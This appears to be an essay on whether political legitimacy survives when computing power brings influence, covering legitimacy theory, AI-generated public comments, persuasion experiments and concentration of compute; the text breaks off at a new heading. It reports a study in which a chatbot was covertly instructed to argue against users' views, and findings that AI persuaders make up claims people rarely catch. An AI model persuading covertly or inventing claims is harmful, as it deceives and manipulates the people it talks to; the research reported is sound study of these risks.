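# Political legitimacy when computing power brings political power

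## What do legitimacy and a computational differential mean?

Political legitimacy is a government's right to rule, as distinct from its ability to make people obey. Philosophers have disagreed since at least Plato about where this right comes from, but most have assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental capacities. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls this assumption cognitive comparability. Computers now do much political work, such as writing letters to officials, summarising bills and sorting applications for benefits, and whoever controls more computing power can do more of it at once. Can a government keep its right to rule if influence over it goes to whoever has the most machines, or to the machines themselves?

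Suppose a legislature is considering a bill on household heating. A dozen volunteers oppose it, writing to their representatives in the evenings and travelling to one hearing. The bill's supporters run a million AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The agents read every amendment overnight, look up each legislator's record, draft a separate brief for each one and answer objections within minutes. They don't lie, and they sign everything as agents of a named sponsor. The sponsor wins this contest and every later one. Each legislator still has one vote and each citizen one ballot. What, if anything, has gone wrong?

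A cruder version of this contest has already taken place. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules that would have phased down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to generate them. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those knew nothing about their letters. That is alarming, but five replies are far too few to draw conclusions about the rest of the comments. A Los Angeles Times story republished by Government Technology attributed the messages to an AI-powered platform, but CiviClick's founder denies having used AI in that campaign.

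People can use AI to flood a public body with submissions without forging any. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes how supporters of a threatened go-kart track in Sydney, with AI help, sent the city council 3,682 submissions on a single application, when the previous record was 800. The operator estimated that staff would need 45 days to read them all. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand on public bodies, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI. The method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused. In almost all of the cases, a person had sent in text that a language model wrote. Agents that work through the whole procedure by themselves were not yet evident, so a million AI lobbyists remain a thought experiment for now.

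US federal agencies are allowed to ignore the volume of comments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive and emphasizes the substance of distinct arguments. But the Act does not bind a regional board in California, where the consultant behind the campaign boasted that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". Discounting repetition also does not protect against a sponsor whose agents can produce a thousand different, well-researched arguments. It may even help that sponsor, because the volunteers have time for only two or three.

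### The right to rule and the belief in it

"Legitimate" has two senses that are often confused. Normative legitimacy is a government's right to rule, judged by a moral standard. Perceived legitimacy is the belief of the governed that their government has that right. The sociologist Max Weber used only the second sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber considered a regime legitimate when its participants have faith in it because of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality.

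Germany between the wars had each kind of legitimacy without the other, at different times. The Weimar Republic had a constitution that an elected assembly adopted in 1919, and by the standard of fair elections its governments had a good claim to rule. Much of the officer corps and the nationalist right never accepted that claim, and neither did the Communists. The dictatorship that followed had no such claim, yet by the later 1930s most Germans seem to have accepted its rule, though the people it persecuted did not. A phrase like "the belief of the governed" can hide the views of such a minority, which knows what the government is doing to it.

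The distinction matters more than usual here because computing power might produce belief. If a ruler could use persuasive machines to make citizens content, we would learn little about the ruler's rights from a survey of how content they were. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber along related lines. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that it is not enough for people to believe it is legitimate.

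### Where the right might come from

Theories of normative legitimacy usually base it on fair procedures, good results, or the consent of citizens (or at least justifiability to them). Each of these grounds leads to a different conclusion about whether the heating bill is legitimate.

On a procedural view of legitimacy, a decision binds people because of how they reached it, and those who dislike the outcome have no further complaint. The philosopher David Estlund objected that flipping a coin is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain what is special about democracy. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. On a thin reading of procedure, the volunteers have no complaint, because anyone may write to a legislator and the legislators voted. Christiano's richer reading may give them one, because they can ask whether a contest they could never win treats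 them as equals in any way they could recognise.

Those who look to results judge legitimacy by what government does for people. Jeremy Bentham held that a law's legitimacy depends on whether it adds to citizens' happiness. Defenders of democracy can argue this way too, and some cite Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines. If the sponsor's bills are better, someone who holds this view should be indifferent to the winning streak or welcome it. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that such reasoning convinces only those who stand to gain. It could also be used to justify epistocracy, meaning rule by those who know more or voting weighted by knowledge.

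Consent is the most familiar ground for legitimacy and in some ways the weakest. John Locke wrote that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. David Hume replied that almost every state began in violence, and that hardly anyone has ever agreed to one. Many later philosophers have therefore based legitimacy on what people could accept instead of what they have accepted. For Rawls, political power is legitimate when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. The sponsor would then owe the volunteers a reason they could accept for an arrangement in which it always prevails, and having more chips is not a promising reason.

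### What unequal influence might violate

Political equality is the principle that each citizen should have an equal say, or an equal opportunity to influence decisions. If a say means a vote, the volunteers and the sponsor in the heating contest have an equal say, but their opportunities to influence the legislature are very unequal. Rawls thought that people with similar talents and motivation should have about the same chance of affecting policy, whatever their social class. His view lets a gifted speaker have more influence than a less talented one. It probably doesn't let someone gain influence by renting that talent, because this is another way of using money to gain influence. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, critics of political equality whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that giving up some of it need not harm legitimacy if the result is a more equal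 society overall.

Public reason is the requirement that political power be justified by reasons citizens can understand and could reasonably accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places the idea between consent and truth. The requirement is not simply to follow principles people already agree to, and a principle can be correct without meeting it. A policy could therefore be the best available and still fail if citizens had no way to follow the only case for it. Rawls confined the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so an ordinary bill about boilers might escape it, but the rules that settle who may vote and how the political process works would not. On his terms, the bill's sponsor may not have to defend it by public reason, but somebody must defend the system that lets processing power decide bills in that way.

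Non-domination is freedom from anyone's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in one's life, whether or not they use it. The idea belongs to republicanism, a tradition of thought that looks back to Rome, and its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates it with a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. Republicans find it absurd to define freedom as only the absence of interference, because the slave would then count as fairly free, and would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. Joseph Priestley made the same point in 1769 about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that if England could compel them to pay one penny, it could compel them to pay their last. For republicans, the remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character.

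Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control a power. Some think it is enough for reliable, widely known rules to constrain whoever holds it. Pettit's standard is stricter because it requires the people subject to the power to control it themselves, in equal shares. By either standard, the worry would remain even if the sponsor left its agents idle for a year. It is weaker than the slave's worry, though, because a sponsor that always wins the argument in front of a legislature still can't do as it likes to people, provided the legislature can still refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the republican tradition distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties. Large holders of computing power include both, so the danger doesn't come only from governments.

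Accountability is an arrangement under which a power-holder must disclose what it does, justify it and face consequences. In the standard analysis, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must tell the forum what it has done, then explain and defend it under questioning. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insisted that consequences be possible, because otherwise a power-holder is only volunteering information. Sanctions need not be formal, so a minister's resignation or a career ruined by bad publicity counts. Transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it.

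These parts can occur separately, as they did in Los Angeles. Disclosure came through public records requests. The justification was only what the firm's founder chose to tell reporters. As for sanction, no formal investigation was under way when Takemura wrote, although campaigners had asked both the state attorney general and the district attorney for one.

### Compute, and three gaps in it

Compute is the processing power available to a person, organisation or machine, whether owned or rented. Engineers measure it in operations per second, or in numbers of chips of a given type, because a newer chip may do the work of many older ones. The difference between owning and renting matters politically, because someone who rents a million agents loses them all when the provider closes the account.

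If a holder's hardware performs C operations per second, and one agent needs c operations per second to work at its normal pace, the holder can run roughly C/c agents at once. But influence does not grow in proportion to the number of agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of agents as one dimension of advantage, alongside their quality and whether a person can get an agent at all. It cites research in which near-identical agents increasingly duplicated each other's output, so the returns from adding more fell sharply. An agent's influence also depends on its access to databases and other software, which no quantity of chips guarantees.

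A computational differential is a large gap in usable processing power. The term covers three situations, which call for different remedies.

The gap in the heating example is between holders of different machines, such as a company with a data centre and a volunteer with a laptop. It can also exist between states. Publishing an AI model for anyone to download narrows the gap less than one might expect. Sharp and colleagues observe that people with free access to a model are still limited by compute, engineering capacity and the expertise to use it, and richer actors have more of all three. Still, a government could in principle close the gap by distributing machines or money.

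Sharing computing power equally would not narrow the gap between machines and unaided humans. If every citizen had an identical computer, the computers might still read, calculate and plan far faster than any of their owners. Citizens could then be equal to one another but all unable to check what the machines recommend.

The remaining gap is between digital minds that run at different speeds. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether a copy of a human brain or an artificial system with interests of its own. Nobody has yet made a working copy of a human brain, and whether any existing AI system has interests is a matter of dispute, so everything about this gap is conjecture. The arithmetic is easy enough to state. Let c now be the operations per second that one such mind needs to think at human speed, and suppose that the cost rises in proportion to speed. A budget of C then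 supports n minds running at s times human speed, where

n × s = C / c.

If C/c is 1,000, the holder can use the same hardware to run a thousand minds at human speed or a single mind that does a day's thinking in under a minute and a half. An electoral law that gives each mind one vote would count a thousand voters in the first case and one in the second.

### How compute could become power

Compute can turn into political power informally, when its holder uses it to influence voters or the officials they elect while the voting rules stay the same. The lobbying agents are an example, and so is a platform that decides which posts people see. Compute can also bring power formally, under a rule that counts it towards a vote. Some shared digital ledgers already work roughly like this under proof of work, a rule that gives participants influence in proportion to the computation they perform. A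 hypothetical example is speed-weighted voting, in which a digital mind's vote would count in proportion to how fast it runs. Formal schemes openly break with one person, one vote, so anybody can see how much voting power a given amount of compute brings and object to it. Under informal influence, the principle still officially holds, and nobody publishes how much power the compute brings.

The claim to test is that political legitimacy fails when more computing power brings more political influence. It has an empirical part and a moral part, and either could be true without the other.

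The empirical part is that actors with more compute more often get their way, other things being equal. Money buys human lobbyists as well as compute, so a rich sponsor's victories do not by themselves show that compute was responsible. Institutions could also stop compute from bringing influence. Scully and Henderson, who work for a nonprofit that promotes public participation, want congressional offices to use software that looks for positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand identical letters would then register as one view held by one cluster of people. To cheat, a sponsor would have to invent many different constituents who agreed only on its bill. The proposal relies on checks of where messages come from to detect this, and a million capable agents would strain those checks.

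The moral part is that a government whose decisions follow compute in this way lacks the right to rule. The use of computers in politics is not enough to remove that right. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that people can properly exercise power through algorithms if they aim at justified ends, use legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. Unequal influence, which every democracy has had, is not enough either. The difficult case is a sponsor that wins honestly, with better arguments. Someone who cares only about results may see nothing to correct, while a republican will want to know whether anyone could stop the sponsor if its arguments got worse.

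## Who holds computing power, and how does it buy influence over voters and officials?

Five American companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its researchers add up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100.

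Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners. They rent most of the compute they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI has also pointed out that a lot of the world's AI compute doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Meta and Google use some of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which may matter more for politics than any chatbot.

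Compute is also geographically concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. They identified cooling equipment in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the chips could draw. From this they estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger*, estimates that the Chinese site can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second and expects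 it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

China ranks second in this comparison, which leaves out most countries. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. The rest can rent capacity abroad or run small models on ordinary machines. Their citizens may use AI as much as anyone, but the hardware they rent is subject to another government's laws, and a foreign company can set the terms on which a local party or ministry uses it.

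Those who hold computing power can turn it into political influence in at least four ways. They can use it to persuade voters, use it to send officials more messages than anyone else can, spend the money they earn from it, or supply it to governments that have come to depend on them.

### Persuading voters

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) suggested that making language models larger would soon add little to their persuasiveness. The researchers had 24 models write short messages on ten US policy issues and tested them in a survey experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size brought roughly the same gain as the one before. The best models at the time were barely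 more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Most of the bigger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the leading models already did perfectly.

AI models can persuade people more through conversation than through one-off messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In one comparison, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. About two-fifths of the effect of those conversations remained a month later.

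The compute used for the models' initial training varied by a factor of more than 10,000 in this study, so the researchers could estimate how compute affects persuasion. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. For the models that AI companies had finished training by their own methods, the estimate fell to 0.32 points, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero.

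Training method affected persuasiveness more than scale did. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points, apparently because of post-training alone, the stage after initial training in which developers shape how a model behaves. Each tenfold increase in initial training compute added 1.59 points, so a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same improvement. The researchers also took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

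A small campaign with a clever engineer can match a large one at persuading voters. This makes a monopoly on persuasion less likely, but it also lets more campaigns persuade effectively. I would not rely too heavily on the contrast between scale and method, because post-training also uses compute, as does generating a dozen replies in order to send one.

The comparison with human experts shows more directly what processing speed can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 5.9 and members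 of the public by 8.2. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the models increased donations, relative to a control group, by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

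So the machines seem to persuade better because they make more claims, an advantage that comes directly from computing power. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says persuasion differs from manipulation because a persuader offers reasons people can inspect and reject. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can do this in principle, but few people will have time to check more than one or two.

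When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations close to polling day, or would need to repeat them.

All these experiments paid people to take part in a political conversation, whereas a real campaign has to find people willing to have one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most laboratory studies ensure that participants receive the message, then measure whether they accept it.

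Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps together. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

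Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by about 21. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had picked a topic with many natural openings and added an economics story to everyone's daily news to create more. Those who did encounter it usually got a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

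This experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and told it to be discreet. It probably also overstates some things, because they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Still, the result is reassuring, and this is the best test so far of whether the owner of a popular chatbot could covertly shift public opinion across a country.

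In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) concludes that the persuasive effects of AI found in studies have not carried over to the real world. The lack of real-world evidence is only moderately informative, because campaigns have little reason to publish their successes and an effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election.

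Access to an audience appears to matter most for political influence, followed by training method and then scale. Even among the leading models, the one with the biggest budget is not necessarily the most persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven of these models in experiments with 19,145 people. As a group, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

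Google and Meta already have an audience, but evidence about what they could do with it is mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months during the 2020 US election. People saw quite different content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. The study tested switching off an algorithm designed to hold attention. An owner who designed one to win an election might influence voters more, but would also run a greater risk of being caught.

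### Filling officials' inboxes

Officials are a smaller audience than voters, and reading letters from the public is part of their job. Sending them millions of letters has never required much computing power. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of people who had not consented. A college student had used simple software to submit another 7.7 million against repeal under made-up names. The student's comments did not prevent the commission from repealing the rule.

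Language models made the letters harder to spot. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, described sending a federal website 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These made up more than half of the comments submitted. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

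In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports the results. On three of the six issues, legislators answered both kinds of email at about the same rate. On the other three, they answered the machine-written emails less often, by about four percentage points on average. Across all six issues the gap was about two points. A reply is a weak measure of influence, because an office can answer an email without anyone there changing their mind. But the experiment does show that legislators could not filter out machine-written emails, even when language models wrote much worse than they do now.

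In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. Many of these complaints presumably came from people with a real grievance who found it difficult to put into formal English. If so, cheap compute allowed people to get a hearing they would not otherwise have had. The go-kart supporters in Sydney were in much the same position.

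A very large computer is therefore least useful for gaining influence through volume. A rented model can write more letters in an afternoon than a legislature can read in a year, and anyone with a modest budget can rent one. Once both sides can do this, extra chips help only if they improve the arguments. The scarce resources are officials' time and the names of real constituents. A sponsor with plenty of compute might still gain by researching each legislator individually, as in the heating example, but nobody has yet run an experiment that has agents do this and measures how legislators vote.

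The flood may do more harm by devaluing letters in general. If officials stop believing that letters come from constituents, they will listen to people they already know, who usually include paid lobbyists.

### Spending the money

Compute also brings influence indirectly, through the money it earns. Any profitable industry can gain influence this way, but the sums are large. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in pledges. It is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It favours light, nationwide regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta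 set up its own political committees.

These groups follow a model set by cryptocurrency companies. Their super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent roughly $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Most of the advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Both candidates lost, but the spending may not have decided either race. Porter was well behind a better-funded rival, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won by 11 points.

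Experiments suggest that political advertising persuades fewer voters than its buyers hope. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments for *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. An industry that wants to remove a particular legislator therefore has a better chance if it spends in a primary, as Fairshake often did.

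Money may have more effect on politicians than on voters. In an experiment by the same two researchers, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When its emails described the people attending as donors instead of local constituents, senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. But getting a meeting doesn't mean winning a vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), and found that most of the estimates showed either no significant effect or the opposite of the expected one.

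None of these studies could detect cases where the threat of spending was enough. If a committee spends $10 million against one legislator, a hundred others may decide that regulating AI is not worth the trouble, without the committee spending anything on them. Researchers who compare spending with results would record only the one contest. The split among AI companies offers some protection, because one group may support a candidate whom another attacks. But that protection lasts only as long as the companies disagree, and they may agree on some questions, such as the taxation of data centres.

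### Governments as customers

A company that supplies something a government needs may not have to persuade anybody to gain influence. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued more generally that officials attend to what businesses want without being asked, because governments depend on businesses for jobs and investment. A cloud provider can also withdraw its service overnight, which gives it an advantage over most other businesses.

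Cloud customers have few alternative suppliers. Britain's competition regulator concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and that less than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Moving a benefits system or a hospital's records to another provider takes engineers, time and money, so a ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms will usually accept them.

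In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using the company's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale, and Microsoft said its own review had found evidence supporting parts of the story. Many people welcomed the decision, but a company's executives were deciding what a state's military could do, and they could have decided the other way. A republican political theorist would object to the executives having that discretion, however well they used it.

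A supplier's home government can also use the supplier's position. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee, under oath, that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Governments also have power over the companies themselves, as American export controls show. Cottier and Bye blame these controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia. The United States depends on companies such as Nvidia but can also tell them where to sell, while a country that has neither chips nor the companies that make them lacks that power over its suppliers.

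Companies that supply AI also have power because they control which arguments their models produce. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that if every side in a dispute can use the same excellent model, the advantage may pass to the company that controls it. Even with equal access for all users, that company could make its model refuse to argue for certain positions or produce weaker arguments for them.

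In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) argues that promises to give everybody a personal superintelligence mean little if a few companies decide how to allocate the machines it runs on. She says four companies other than Meta hold more than 70% of AI compute, but Epoch AI reaches that figure only by including Meta. This error does not affect her argument, which is about who decides how compute is allocated.

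The evidence for this last route consists of individual cases and a plausible mechanism. Nobody has measured how often governments change a policy to keep a supplier happy, which would be difficult because a minister who drops a proposal in advance leaves little trace. The mechanism is still hard to dismiss because it does not require anyone to change their mind.

### Do the rich already get the policies they want?

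Political scientists have argued for more than a decade over whether wealth brings this sort of influence in the United States. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page began the current debate with *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in national policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side the main interest groups were on.

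Gilens and Page used one statistical model to separate the influence of middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups on policy, because middle-income people mostly agreed with the affluent. The estimated effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. For middle-income people it was 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero, although their views had seemed to predict policy fairly well when taken alone. Policy changes happened about 18% of the time when few affluent people supported them and about 45% of the time when most did.

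Critics replied that the data could not support the conclusions drawn from the model. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir noted that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and used simulations to argue that it could easily miss real influence by average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien counted how often affluent and middle-income Americans got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

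Gilens answered that agreement is different from influence. If ordinary people get what they want only when richer people want it too, he argued, they have "democracy by coincidence". He also pointed out that a simple count gives a disagreement of two percentage points the same weight as one of forty. In his earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), he had looked at proposals on which affluent and middle-income people differed by at least ten points. On those proposals, policy followed the views of the affluent and showed almost no relation to those of middle-income people.

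The critics are probably right that average citizens influence American policy more than a coefficient of 0.03 indicates. But Gilens is right about what so low a number would mean, and his complaint is close to the republican one about the slave with a kind master. Someone who gets good policies because the powerful happen to share her preferences has no protection if theirs change.

Applying these studies to compute takes care, because the affluent in them are households at the 90th percentile, many of them dentists and engineers, and surveys reach too few owners of data centres to support conclusions about them. A similar study of compute would need a long list of decisions on which the main holders of compute and most citizens disagreed, and no such list exists. Researchers would also need a way to separate the effect of chips from the effect of money. They would have to account for the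 fact that influence is already unequal, so compute might only move it from one rich group to another.

### What is a thousandfold advantage worth?

Suppose that the sponsor of the heating bill has a thousand times as much compute as the volunteers who oppose it. It could spend all of this on training a better persuader. If the 2025 estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues holds over such a range, a ratio of k in training compute is worth

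1.59 × log₁₀(k)

points on a 100-point scale. For k = 1,000 that is about 4.8 points for each person who has a conversation. If one citizen in fifty does, the average opinion of the whole population moves by about a tenth of a point. After several months, if only about a seventh of the effect survives, it has moved by little more than a hundredth of a point. A thousandfold advantage has almost vanished.

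The sponsor could instead run more copies of the same model. Diminishing returns of this kind don't apply, because a thousand times as many copies can hold a thousand times as many conversations. The limit is the number of people willing to talk. Suppose the volunteers can run 500 conversations and the sponsor 500,000, in a city where 20,000 people are willing to discuss heaters with a chatbot. The sponsor can reach all 20,000, so its advantage in reach is 40 to 1 rather than 1,000 to 1, which is still enough to dominate the discussion.

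Elections and votes in a legislature have another feature, which is that the winner takes everything. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. If one side has k times the resources of the other, its chance of winning is

kʳ / (kʳ + 1),

where r measures how strongly the outcome responds to resources. With r at zero, resources make no difference and each side has an even chance. The table gives the results for k = 1,000, assuming that ten bills come up one after another and that each contest is independent.

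| r | Sponsor's chance of winning one bill | Volunteers' chance of winning at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 66.6% | 98% |

With r at 1, the volunteers are effectively shut out and can fairly ask whether the legislature treats them as equals. With r at 0.1, they lose two bills in three, which is roughly what many small parties accept in existing democracies. The persuasion experiments suggest that r is low for contests over public opinion. It could be much higher for a supplier that can switch off a ministry's computers, but nobody has estimated it in either case.

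## What happens to citizens' power when rulers no longer need their work?

Computing power can shift political power even if its holders never persuade a voter or lobby an official. Governments depend on the work of many people, who can refuse to continue. If machines take over that work, those people lose a source of bargaining power, even if they keep the vote.

Rulers have depended on people to do at least four things: work in the economy, pay taxes, serve in armies and police forces, and staff the offices that carry out decisions. Each role gives people a way to resist, because workers can strike, taxpayers can evade taxes, soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall decisions. Rulers who know this have a reason to keep people fairly content, even in countries without elections. AI and robots might eventually fill all four roles. Elections could then continue, but a government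 that ignored the results would have much less to fear.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, such as by voting, from the influence they have because states cannot function without them. It suggests that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that it is easy to overlook because every state so far has depended on its people. The paper traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers.

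Rulers' dependence on citizens matters most in a crisis. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had plenty of weapons, but commanders would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

There is fairly good historical evidence that citizens have power when rulers depend on their work, but the claim that machines will end this dependence is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, through every earlier wave of automation. They think AI may break the pattern because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but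 gave even odds that it would automate every human occupation only by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely on either date.

### Democracy as a concession

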